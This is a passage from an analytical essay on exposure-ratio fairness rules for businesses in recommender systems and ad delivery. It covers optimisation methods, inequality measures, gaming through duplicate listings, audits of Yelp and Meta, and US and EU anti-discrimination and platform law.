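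To comply honestly, the platform would have to show C mostly to people who value it at 0.1. If A and B each gain one impression, C must get 0.8 of one. Together these 2.8 impressions are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.08 = 1.98, or 0.71 each, which is less than the 0.75 from the platform's own content.

Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, using a simulation of job, housing and credit ads. Each run had 1,000 men and 1,000 women. For each user, the platform either showed the ad and earned the advertiser's bid if the user clicked, or showed something else and earned a fixed amount. In one scenario, men and women were equally likely to click and the bid was 0.2. Showing something else earned 0.03 for a man and anywhere from 0.03 to 1 for a woman, because other advertisers were competing to reach women.

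Without a rule, the platform shows the ad to men whose chance of clicking is above 0.03/0.2 = 15%. If the alternative earned 0.1 for women, women would need a chance above 50%. Baumann and colleagues required the platform to show the ad to equal shares of men and women. When the alternative earned enough for women, the most profitable way to comply was to show the ad to fewer men without showing it to more women. Once it earned about 0.35 for women, the most profitable choice was to show the ad to nobody.

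They then added a second limit, which kept total impressions the same as without the fairness rule. The platform could no longer comply by cutting men's impressions alone, so women gained and the platform bore the cost. A recommender could similarly add one more linear limit to keep the total exposure of all businesses from falling.

Meta's ad delivery system has the same gap. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing ads, and it later applied the new system to job and credit ads. The system compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) points out that Meta could meet its targets by showing ads less often to the better-served group, because nothing requires total impressions to stay the same. Ebadolahi gives no evidence that Meta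 has done this.

### Taxes and subsidies in a market for ad slots

When businesses pay for exposure, a platform can enforce a limit through prices. *Parity in Markets* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) shows how this works in a Fisher market, where buyers with fixed budgets compete for a limited supply, as advertisers do for ad slots.

One optimisation problem gives both the allocation and the prices in such a market, and each price equals the shadow price of the supply limit. Peysakhovich and colleagues add fairness limits to this problem. Any linear limit has its own shadow price, which becomes a tax or subsidy. If the limit E(b) ≥ 0.8 · E(c) had a shadow price of 0.1, business b would get a subsidy of 0.10 per slot and business c would pay a tax of 0.08 per slot. These are the same bonus and deduction as in the linear program, but paid in money.

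But buyers can respond to these prices by leaving. In one example, two advertisers must buy equal amounts of two types of slot, and two others are free to buy what they like. One restricted advertiser values the first type at 1.5 and the second at 0.4, and the other has the opposite preferences. Before the rule, each bought a third of the slots of its preferred type at a price of 1.5. Under the rule, the price of each type falls to 1, but a pair with one slot of each type still costs 2 and is worth only 1.9 to either of them. Both leave, and the unrestricted advertisers get every slot at the lower price. This outcome satisfies the rule because each restricted advertiser buys the same amount of both types, which is none.

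A minimum on the group's total exposure avoids this outcome and needs only one subsidy, the same for every protected purchase. But it can still hurt the buyers it is meant to help. In another example, such a rule raised the disadvantaged group's share of a popular slot from 17% to 50%. One of the group's two members was no better off, and the other was worse off because competitors who lost the popular slot moved to the slot this member preferred.

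### The case for a ratio

A ratio of 0.8 means the same thing however many users show up, so an app can set it without forecasting traffic. A minimum does require a forecast. If an app promises three restaurants 16 impressions each and only 40 users show up, it can't keep the promise. If 1,000 show up, the promise guarantees them very little.

However, a minimum can also adjust to traffic if the app calculates it from the actual number of users, as FairRec's formula allows. The app then compares each business's exposure with the average instead of the leader's. Adjusting to traffic is therefore an advantage of a ratio only over minimums set as a fixed number of impressions.

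Ratios are also easy to check. An auditor needs only impression counts from the platform's logs to compare exposure per business, plus some allowance for chance. To check that a platform maximised a welfare function, the auditor would need the platform's utility estimates for every user and would have to solve the optimisation problem again. A ratio that divides exposure by relevance has part of the same difficulty, because the auditor has to rely on the platform's relevance scores.

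The auditor still needs access to the logs. Ebadolahi reports that outsiders can't fully audit Meta's system because the company doesn't release enough data.

A platform can write "no group gets less than 80% of another group's exposure rate" into a policy that a restaurant owner can understand. The owner couldn't tell from a weight of λ = 0.9 what to expect. But a single number also leaves room for selective compliance. Meta's settlement sets a target for the fraction of housing ads that meet its standard, and an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Ebadolahi notes that Meta could therefore apply the system only to ads with few impressions, which would leave out a much larger share of impressions than the target suggests. A policy based on a ratio has to specify which businesses and impressions it covers.

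These advantages are strongest when a platform compares a few large groups and keeps their total exposure from falling. For individual restaurants, a minimum that adjusts to traffic seems better, because then one unpopular restaurant can't limit the exposure of all the others.

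## What can still be unfair when the ratio is met?

A ratio between a few large groups is easy to audit, but it limits only the groups' totals. Suppose an app compares ten chain restaurants with ten independent ones and gives each group 1,000 impressions a week. The exposure ratio is 1, the highest possible, even if every chain restaurant gets 100 impressions while one independent gets 900 and the other nine get about 11 each.

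### Inequality inside a group

The generalised entropy index, a family of inequality measures from welfare economics, can show where such inequality lies. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* builds a diagnostic framework on it. For M businesses with exposures E(b) and average exposure Ē, the index is

GEI(α) = 1/(M · α · (α − 1)) · Σ [(E(b)/Ē)^α − 1]

It is zero when all businesses get the same exposure. The parameter α, unrelated to the earlier ones, sets which end of the distribution counts most. Values near 0 emphasise neglected businesses, and a value of 2 emphasises the most exposed. (At exactly 0 and 1 the formula would divide by zero, so logarithmic versions replace it.)

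The index is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if every business got its group's average. The within-group part is a weighted sum of each group's own index. In the example, with α = 2, the between-group part is zero and the within-group part is 1.78, all of it from the independents. The largest gap that the four-fifths rule allows between these two groups is 889 impressions against 1,111. If each group shared its impressions equally, that gap would give an index of only 0.006. The within-group inequality in the example, which the rule does not limit, is almost 300 times as large.

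The researchers tested eight fairness methods, each combined with two standard recommenders. The providers in their data were publishers of computer games on Steam, brands in Amazon's video and games category, and breweries whose beers are reviewed on the site BeerAdvocate. The researchers tuned every method to keep about 90% of the original recommender's accuracy, so that no method could look fairer just by recommending worse items.

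When providers were grouped by catalogue size, most of the inequality was within groups, especially for games and beer. When the same providers were grouped by how much their items had been used in the past, inequality between groups often made up a much larger share. A platform that compared providers with small, medium and large catalogues could therefore meet a ratio and leave most of the inequality in place.

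The choice of α also changed which method looked fairest. In one of the beer tests, FairRec did best when α was 0 or 0.5, and a method called ElasticRank did best when it was 1 or 2. That fits FairRec's design, which guarantees a minimum exposure but sets no maximum. In one of the Amazon tests, another method lowered the Gini index from 0.92 to 0.89 but raised GEI(0) from 9.5 to 13.2, so exposure became more equal by the first measure and less equal by the second.

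We can learn little about the smallest businesses from these results. The researchers merged all providers with fewer than ten items into one artificial provider, which for beer meant combining 614 breweries. GEI(0) also becomes infinite if any provider has no exposure, so they added a tiny constant to every provider's exposure. With one recommender, 23 of the 42 Steam publishers had no exposure before any fairness method was applied. Changing the constant from a trillionth to a billionth of the average reversed the ranking of two methods.

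A platform can fix the imbalance in the example by adding a linear cap on each business's exposure, such as E(b) ≤ 0.25 · E(g), where E(g) is its group's total exposure. The leading independent would drop from 900 impressions to 250, and the other nine could get about 83 each. The right cap depends on how much of the leader's advantage reflects what users want.

### Equal impressions, unequal orders

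Two restaurants can also get the same number of impressions but very different numbers of orders. Suppose each gets 1,000 impressions. Restaurant A gets 800 at dinner time and 200 in mid-afternoon, and restaurant B gets the reverse. If users order from 10% of dinner impressions and 2% of afternoon ones, A gets 84 orders and B gets 36. The exposure ratio is 1, but the ratio of orders is 0.43.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, propose comparing income instead of exposure, where income means revenue, orders or any other measurable benefit to the provider. A business's income is its exposure in each situation multiplied by the income per unit of exposure in that situation, summed over time. If the app can estimate the income per unit of exposure in advance, total income is still a weighted sum of the probabilities, so a constraint on the ratio of incomes fits into the linear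 program. In the example, the app would count one dinner impression as five afternoon ones.

Li and colleagues designed an algorithm for this purpose. In tests, it made income fairer than adapted versions of existing exposure methods did, while keeping rankings about as useful. The income values were partly synthetic, though the researchers calibrated them to real advertising and shopping logs.

Users' prejudices can cause the same gap. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Fair ranking*, a critical review of the field. Two employers each see a list of three workers, and the first, second and third positions get 60%, 30% and 10% of an employer's attention. One list has a red-group worker followed by two from the blue group, and the other has a blue-group worker followed by two from the red group. Each group's exposure totals 1. But if the second employer skips the blue-group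 worker and treats the next two as first and second, the red group actually gets 1.5 and the blue group 0.4.

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested whether moving women up a list of candidates gets more of them chosen. They had 1,079 people play employers and choose four of ten candidates for each of three jobs (shopping, event staffing and help with moving). The profiles came from the freelancing site TaskRabbit, and each list had seven men and three women, with most of the women originally near the bottom. Moving women up generally got more of them chosen. It helped less for jobs where the participants had a persistent gender preference, and more when the women's profiles resembled the men's. Some participants deliberately picked from the bottom to give inexperienced people a chance. The participants weren't spending their own money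 on a real job, so actual employers might behave differently.

A restaurant may get few orders because its food is bad, so equalising income isn't always the right fix. If users order from one restaurant on 10% of impressions and from another on 2%, an income ratio of 0.8 requires four times as many impressions for the worse one. Li and colleagues avoid this by making income proportional to relevance. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) instead requires that no item would do better with another item's positions than with its own. The allocation fails this test for restaurant B, which would get 84 orders instead of 36 with A's time slots. A restaurant with bad food and the same slots as its rival would gain nothing by swapping, so the test would not count its low orders as unfair.

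### When attention does harm

Exposure rules are based on the assumption that more exposure is better for whoever gets it. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where this is often false, a dating platform on which AI agents start conversations for their users. Some recipients welcome these messages and others find them a nuisance. The researchers proved that giving two groups equal exposure generally means giving them unequal numbers of unwanted messages.

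Suppose the platform contacts the most willing 10% of each group. In group A, 50% of those people welcome the message, and in group B, 70% do. Per 100 members, A gets 5 unwanted messages and B gets 3. In general, if the platform contacts a fraction t of a group, and the average willingness among its most willing fraction t is m(t), the burden per member is

h(t) = t · (1 − m(t))

With equal exposure, the same share t of each group is contacted, so the burdens are equal only if m(t) is also the same, meaning that the people contacted in both groups are equally willing on average. If A is less willing at every t, its burden is higher at every t. Burden also rises with t, because each further contact goes to someone less willing. Equalising the burdens therefore requires contacting a smaller share of A than of the other group, which makes exposure unequal.

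Leshchikova and colleagues estimated the size of this conflict from a survey of 2,499 dating platform users. The women surveyed were less willing than the men to engage with another person's agent.

| Share of users contacted | Women's exposure / men's with no rule | Ratio that equalises burden | Women's burden / men's at equal exposure | Welcome contacts lost at equal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
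| 10% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.2% |

At 10%, a four-fifths rule would forbid the policy that shares the burden equally, because its exposure ratio is 0.70. At 25%, the rule would allow it.

The last column is the basis for the paper's claim that the efficiency loss from equal exposure is "second-order", meaning small next to the choice between the two kinds of fairness. Part of this follows from the mathematics. With no rule, the platform uses the same willingness cut-off for both groups, so the first people it swaps are almost equally willing and the swap loses almost nothing. How quickly the loss then grows depends on the data. It stayed small in this survey because men's and women's answers overlapped a lot, and it reached 3.7% in a wider set of tests. In the earlier example with two restaurants, equal exposure reduced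 welfare by 10.6% because the app ran out of users with little preference between them.

Errors in the scores can make a platform pass the rule while it does more harm. In a simulation based on the survey, doubling the measurement error for women raised their exposure ratio from 0.62 to 0.90. But more of the additional messages went to women whose scores were mistakenly high, and the burden ratio rose from 0.73 to 1.61.

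The survey measured what people said rather than what they did, and dating-app users are in a different position from a restaurant that joined an app to find customers. Still, a restaurant can get too much attention if its kitchen is full, or if it pays for clicks from people who never order. An app could let owners cap their own exposure. It could also limit unwanted impressions directly, since they are also a weighted sum. Leshchikova and colleagues say that a platform must respect opt-outs before it considers any fairness target.

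### Scores that carry old inequality

Rules that use relevance depend on the accuracy of the relevance scores, which apps usually learn from clicks. But users can click only on items they notice. Li and colleagues use a common model in which the chance of a click is the chance that the user looks at the item multiplied by the chance that it is relevant.

Suppose two equally good restaurants each appear on 1,000 screens, and each is relevant to 10% of users. The app puts the first at the top, where 80% of users see it, and the second far down, where 20% do. They get 80 and 20 clicks. If the app uses clicks to measure relevance, the first restaurant scores four times as high as the second. If exposure should be proportional to relevance, the first should then get four times the exposure, which it already does. The measured ratio is therefore 1, and the constraint requires no change.

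If the app knows what share of users look at each position, it can divide each restaurant's clicks by the share for its position. Both restaurants then have a score of 100. This correction fails for a restaurant that nobody saw, so the app also needs to show some restaurants at random.

*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) cites earlier evidence that an item's score also depends on whether it usually appears beside popular or unpopular ones. A good noodle shop always listed next to the local favourite will seem worse than it is. Models of how users choose among the options on the screen can reduce both this bias and the bias from unequal exposure, though other errors may remain.

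A fairness rule may give a platform more reason to make its scores more accurate. Singh and colleagues consider a job portal that can recommend either a candidate it knows well or one whose merit is uncertain. Without a fairness rule, the portal picks the familiar candidate and gains very little from learning more. If it must give the uncertain candidate a fair chance, it loses more by not knowing that candidate's merit and so gains more from better information.

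### What an audit of Yelp could and couldn't see

Location can start the same loop, because restaurants in busy areas collect more reviews. Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*, looked for signs of this in nine US cities. They recorded Yelp's rankings twice a day for 15 days in March 2023, covering 2,868 restaurants in total. They defined a hotspot as a cluster of at least six restaurants, counting restaurants as neighbours if they were within 200 metres of each other.

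Restaurants in hotspots had more exposure than other restaurants in every city. After adjusting for stars, the number of reviews and amenities, the difference was 0.023 on a scale where a permanent first place scores 1. For a restaurant in tenth place, that is equivalent to moving up to about eighth. One extra star was associated with a difference of only 0.010. All these factors together explained only 8% of the variation in exposure.

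The link between hotspots and who lives nearby was less consistent. In Chicago, hotspots were mostly in wealthy and highly educated areas. The researchers found full or partial support for such links in Anchorage, New Orleans, San Francisco and New York, but none in San Jose, Corpus Christi, Los Angeles or Seattle. Comparing businesses by size or by their owners' ethnicity could therefore miss a disadvantage that follows neighbourhoods, while comparing neighbourhoods might reveal a problem in one city but not in another.

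Singhal and colleagues also compared about 708,000 reviews that Yelp displayed normally with 179,000 that it had moved to a less visible "not recommended" section. The median hidden review came from someone who had written two reviews, compared with 24 for the median displayed review. After adjusting for length, spelling, tone and the likelihood of being fake, they found that Yelp was still more likely to hide reviews by less-established users. This could hurt restaurants whose customers rarely use Yelp, but the audit didn't test that.

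The study also could not show why hotspot restaurants ranked higher. The researchers had no access to Yelp's algorithm or training data. They wanted to adjust for recent reviews, but Yelp blocked their crawler, sometimes for a week. They could see only the restaurants that Yelp listed, between 271 and 353 per city, and they estimated exposure from rank without knowing how many people had viewed the listings. Finding the cause would probably take an experiment on Yelp itself.

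### One owner, several listings

If a rule guarantees exposure to each listing, an owner can get more exposure by registering more listings. This is easy on delivery apps, because one kitchen can sell the same food under several names.

Suppose ten owners each have one restaurant on an app, and the restaurants share 1,300 impressions. Under the four-fifths rule, the least-shown restaurant must get at least 106 of them. If one owner then lists the same kitchen under five names, the app can give each of those five listings 80 impressions and each of the other nine restaurants 100. The ratio is still 0.8, but the owner of the copies gets 400 impressions, four times as many as any other owner. Without the rule, the app could have ignored the copies. Patro and colleagues warn that fair ranking can encourage such duplication for this reason.

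Counting by owner removes the reward for duplicate listings. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) counts this way, adding up the exposure of all of a provider's items, but a chain with 40 real branches would then be entitled to no more exposure than a single café. The entropy-index framework instead uses the average exposure per item. This treats the chain better but rewards duplicate listings again, because each new listing adds to the owner's total exposure while the average stays the same. A delivery app could count licensed kitchens, which are harder to invent than names.

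Counting by owner also fails if the app doesn't know who owns each business. Patro and colleagues suggest giving weight to things that are hard to duplicate, such as the number of reviews, but some of these are fairly easy to fake. *Anduin* (2026), which proposes a reputation system for marketplaces used by AI agents, points out that a seller can inflate its count of distinct buyers by making tiny payments to itself. Fake orders on a delivery app would cost more, since the app takes a commission on each.

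Another approach gives no extra weight to near-identical entries. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes work by Berriaud and Wattenhofer that makes this idea precise, but notes that identical reports can come from independent observers. Likewise, two unrelated pizzerias can have almost the same menu, and an app that merged them would take exposure from both.

### Fair today, unfair next year

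Many of these failures illustrate a general objection that Patro and colleagues raise in their 2022 review. They argue that most researchers who study fair ranking consider one ranking at a time, or add up exposure over many, and so miss the context and what happens afterwards. Early exposure leads to more exposure later, and businesses change what they offer to suit the algorithm. Visitors also arrive from search engines and social media, which the platform doesn't control.

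Other parts of the same app can also undo a fair ranking. In one of the review's examples, five products each get 20% of the recommendations. Every product page also suggests two similar items, and a fifth of its visitors click through to one of them. Two of the products appear in most of the suggestions and get 24% of the exposure, while one that appears in none drops to 16%. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.67. A platform could prevent this by counting exposure from every part of the app.

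Later work has answered some of the objection. Income fairness takes account of when an impression occurs. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) distinguishes fairness at every step from fairness over a longer period, and favours continual correction through feedback rather than fixed limits. The controllers already described use such feedback, but mostly to correct exposure rather than what businesses gain from it. Researchers have also modelled businesses that leave or put in less effort, and the test on Kwai measured whether creators kept posting.

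Much less has changed in how researchers evaluate fairness. The entropy-index framework is newer than the review, but it still measures exposure from fixed recommendation lists and leaves feedback over time to future work. The review also asked platforms to share data that includes dates, page layout changes and the results of other recommendation features, because outsiders can't study long-run effects without it. It questioned whether theories about distributing essentials such as jobs and housing apply to online shopping, where one sale rarely changes anyone's life. But a restaurant that depends on an app for most of its orders could lose its livelihood if it loses enough of them.

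## Does the law require, allow or forbid such a constraint?

No known US or EU law sets a minimum exposure ratio for businesses. A platform can usually adopt one voluntarily. In the United States, however, a platform that groups businesses by their owners' race risks discrimination lawsuits from owners who lose impressions.

### Why the hiring rule doesn't cover restaurants

Title VII, the statute behind the four-fifths rule, binds employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes. A restaurant that sells meals through a delivery app is neither an employee nor an applicant, so its owner can't use Title VII to challenge a low ranking, even if the exposure ratio is 0.1. A site that recommends job candidates to recruiters, however, may count as an employment agency.

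Other federal laws deal with discrimination in housing, credit and federally funded programmes, but none covers restaurant rankings in general. The four-fifths rule applies to sellers on a platform only by analogy.

### How the rule lost official support

The rule's future is uncertain even in employment. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, made disparate-impact cases a low priority under every statute with such liability, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026). Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, also asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The office's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), issued on 9 June, concludes that it isn't.

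The argument starts from the observation that nearly every test or job requirement has unequal results for some group. An employer who might be liable for those results has a reason to adjust hiring by race until the numbers look safe. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, so the government can't push employers into doing it either. The Office of Legal Counsel would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting hidden intent, with three limits:

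1. An employer only has to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
2. The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the gap.
3. They must also identify an alternative that would work equally well for the employer and produce a smaller gap.

The opinion's list of presumptively job-related practices includes high-school graduation requirements, although Duke Power lost *Griggs* partly over such a requirement. The opinion attributes the *Griggs* decision to the serious risk that the company, which had a history of segregation, had discriminated intentionally.

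The opinion mainly objects to the EEOC's encouragement of affirmative action and its demand for validation studies, which can involve 34 "essential" items of documentation. It doesn't single out the 80% figure. It accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intent, so a selection ratio of 0.5 could still help a plaintiff.

Four agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, in 1978. All four or their successors have now moved against them:

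- The Justice Department issued the opinion.
- The Labor Department had its own copy for federal contractors. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed it with effect from 26 October 2026.
- The Office of Personnel Management, which succeeded the Civil Service Commission, deleted references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring regulations. OPM cited the June opinion, but kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related.
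- The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive parts. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), it aimed for a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027.

By 20 October the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review, a step reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule is known to have appeared by early December, so the four-fifths rule seems to remain in the EEOC's guidelines for now.

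The EEOC can withdraw the interpretive parts fairly easily because they never had the force of law. Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only about procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. A separate proposal, which has to go through public comment, would end employers' duty to keep the records needed to analyze hiring by race and sex. That proposal could matter more in practice, because nobody can calculate a selection rate without the records.

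The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, also announced on 7 August 2026 that it would bring no more claims based on disparate impact or "unfair discrimination". Under the previous administration, it had argued that discrimination could be an "unfair" practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. That law isn't limited to jobs, housing or credit, so the FTC's earlier position was perhaps the closest that federal law came to covering recommendations in general. Consumer Finance Monitor considers the end of "unfair discrimination" claims just as significant as the end of disparate impact claims, because it reverses the agency's own reading of Section 5. The FTC will still pursue intentional discrimination in credit.

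### What the withdrawals leave in place

Disparate impact remains part of employment law despite these changes. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and only Congress can repeal it. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) points out that an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel doesn't bind the courts. Workers can still sue under the existing precedents, even without the EEOC's help. The National Law Review adds that employers also lose, because the Guidelines gave them an accepted method for proving that a test was job-related, and courts might not keep using it after the EEOC withdraws it.

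Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The audit uses the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum ratio. A law could similarly require platforms to publish their exposure ratios without setting a minimum.

A group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal of the June opinion on 1 July. As Husch Blackwell summarises it, they object that:

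- Title VII was never only about motive. Since 1964 it has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities.
- The opinion leans heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.
- A standard under which only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" are unlawful contradicts both the statute and Supreme Court precedent.
- The opinion offers no evidence that disparate-impact law pressures employers into race-based decisions.
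- Disparate impact is one of the few legal checks on automated hiring systems.

Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that an AI tool can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. The law applies the same test to such a tool as to any other screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

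The former officials seem to have the better argument on the wording of the statute. The statute's term is "business necessity", which under the opinion means little more than "helpful". Their complaint about evidence is only partly fair, because the opinion does describe a case in which an employer made a race-based decision for fear of liability, though one city's fire department doesn't establish a general pattern. Whether disparate-impact law is constitutional is unsettled, because the Supreme Court expressly avoided the question in that case.

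### Ricci and the risk of correcting a ratio

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) arose from the written and oral promotion exams that New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters. Among the candidates for lieutenant, 25 of 43 white firefighters passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black firefighters (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic firefighters (20%). The Black and Hispanic pass rates were 0.54 and 0.34 times the white rate. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion to lieutenant were white. The city threw the results out because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

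They won by five votes to four. The Court agreed that the exam results fell well short of the four-fifths rule, and that this was enough to start a disparate-impact claim. But it held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer can do that only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. A ratio below four-fifths is far from enough on its own, because the employer might still be able to justify the exam.

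So even where the four-fifths rule applies, failing it doesn't entitle an employer to correct the outcome by race. An exposure constraint between racial groups would make such a correction automatically. In the earlier example with ten minority-owned restaurants, passing the test per business would require adding a bonus to those restaurants' scores, which would cause the other 90 to lose about 35 impressions a month each on average. A white owner could then claim that the app showed their restaurant less often because of their race, and the app's code would be evidence for the claim.

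The Court gave employers more freedom before a test takes place, when they may consider how to design it so that everyone gets a fair opportunity, whatever their race. By analogy, an app could compare exposure across racial groups, find that it gives some restaurants needlessly small delivery areas, and enlarge the area of every restaurant with that problem. That seems much safer legally than a bonus, because no restaurant's score depends on its owner's race.

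The Office of Legal Counsel might object even to a neutral change, which it considers intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. Courts haven't generally gone that far. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review a decision upholding a Virginia high school's race-neutral admissions policy, although critics said the school had adopted it to change the racial mix.

### Contracts with restaurants

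*Ricci* interprets Title VII, so it doesn't bind a delivery app in its dealings with restaurants. Section 1981 (42 U.S.C. § 1981), which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, is more likely to apply. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens have, and since 1991 it has expressly covered the benefits and terms of an existing contract. A restaurant has a contract with the app that lists it, and its owner could argue that placement in the listings is one of the benefits.

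Section 1981 applies to private companies and protects white people as well as minorities. But it covers only intentional discrimination, so a low exposure ratio doesn't violate it. Intentional discrimination can be hard to prove for a business that wants more exposure. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a company owned by Byron Allen, a Black entrepreneur, sued the cable operator Comcast for declining to carry its television channels. Comcast cited limited capacity and weak demand. The Supreme Court held that the company had to show that Comcast would have acted differently if Allen hadn't been Black.

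A restaurant with few impressions would face the same difficulty, because the app could point to low predicted relevance. A restaurant that lost impressions to a racial exposure constraint would have a much easier case, because its lawyers could run the linear program with and without the constraint to show which impressions it lost because of race. An app therefore runs little risk under Section 1981 if it leaves a large racial gap in exposure, but a real risk if it closes the gap with a race-based bonus.

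The Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm in Atlanta, ran a contest that awarded $20,000 grants to businesses owned by Black women. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the contest probably violated Section 1981, because entering it created a contract and only Black women could enter. The fund later closed the contest as part of a settlement.

In 2020, Uber Eats waived delivery fees on orders from some Black-owned restaurants. Lawyers then filed about 31,000 arbitration claims for customers who said that the waiver violated California's civil rights law. A New York appeals court ruled in 2022 only on the arbitration fees, so its decision doesn't establish whether the waiver was lawful. An exposure bonus is less visible to customers than a fee waiver, but it disadvantages competing restaurants more directly by reducing their exposure.

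A platform can avoid most of these risks by choosing other groups:

| How the app compares businesses | Main risk under US discrimination law |
|---|---|
| Each business separately | Little, since the owner's identity plays no part |
| Small and large, or new and established | Little, since the law doesn't protect a business's size or age |
| By neighbourhood | Little, unless the app chose the areas to change the racial balance |
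| By the owner's sex | Mostly state law, since Section 1981 doesn't cover sex |
| By the owner's race or ethnicity | High, under Section 1981 and state law |

Rules based on neighbourhood need some care because neighbourhoods often differ in racial make-up. If an app helps restaurants outside busy areas because they get fewer reviews, and many of them happen to be minority-owned, that racial effect alone doesn't make the rule intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state preference for veterans in government jobs, even though nearly all veterans were men, because the state hadn't adopted it in order to disadvantage women. But if an internal memo described a neighbourhood rule as a substitute for a racial quota, the rule would count as intentional discrimination.

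A government that required the constraint would face further limits. In *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that reserved 30% of the value of city construction contracts for minority-owned firms, because Richmond hadn't shown that it was remedying specific past discrimination. A law imposing exposure ratios by race would probably fail for the same reason. A law imposing them for small businesses would avoid that problem, but platforms might still argue that it interferes with their freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated some curated social-media feeds as expression, but left open how far this extends to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour.

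### What EU law says about ranking

European law more directly regulates how platforms rank businesses, but it works through disclosure and fair competition. The Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which main factors determine ranking and why those factors matter more than others. If a business can pay for a better position, the platform has to disclose that too, but it doesn't have to reveal its algorithm. An app could therefore show one restaurant a thousand times as often as another and still comply with the regulation, as long as it made these disclosures.

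In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to repeal most of this regulation, arguing that newer laws already cover much of what it covers. The repeal will take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. If they do, the Digital Services Act will still require many online platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems.

Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act goes beyond disclosure. It bars very large companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", such as Alphabet and Booking, from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. It also requires their ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. In March 2025 the Commission told Alphabet of its preliminary view that Google Search favours Google's own services, including its shopping and hotel results.

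Article 6(5) and an exposure ratio address different problems. Google might not break Article 6(5) by giving one independent hotel 1,000 impressions and another 10, as long as the conditions were fair and neither hotel belonged to Google. But the platform described earlier met a ratio of 0.8 by filling 93 of 100 slots with its own content. A gatekeeper that did this could break Article 6(5) while passing the four-fifths rule, if that content competed with the restaurants.

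EU law also forbids indirect race discrimination in many services, without requiring proof of intent, so a minority owner might have a better case in Europe than under Section 1981. But these rules set no numerical threshold either.

### The limits in Meta's settlement

US authorities have agreed on numerical targets for exposure at least once, though the targets concerned the people who see ads rather than businesses. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's system violated the Fair Housing Act by discriminating in deciding who saw housing ads. The parties settled in 2022 and agreed on targets for Meta's new delivery system in January 2023.

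The targets limit the variance, which is the share of impressions that would have to go to a different group for an ad's viewers to match its eligible audience. The eligible audience is the users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices. If half of them are women but women receive 40% of the impressions, the variance is 10%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of covered housing ads when comparing men and women, and for 81.0% when comparing estimated racial and ethnic groups. An outside reviewer checked the results.

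A limit on variance can be much looser than the four-fifths rule, especially for small groups:

| Women's or minority group's share of the eligible audience | Smallest share of impressions with a variance of 10% | Smallest share under the four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 10% | 0% | 8.2% |

In the last row, an ad could reach nobody in a group that makes up a tenth of its eligible audience and still meet the target. A ratio would reveal this, but a difference is less sensitive to chance when a group is small, which matters if an ad has only a few hundred impressions.

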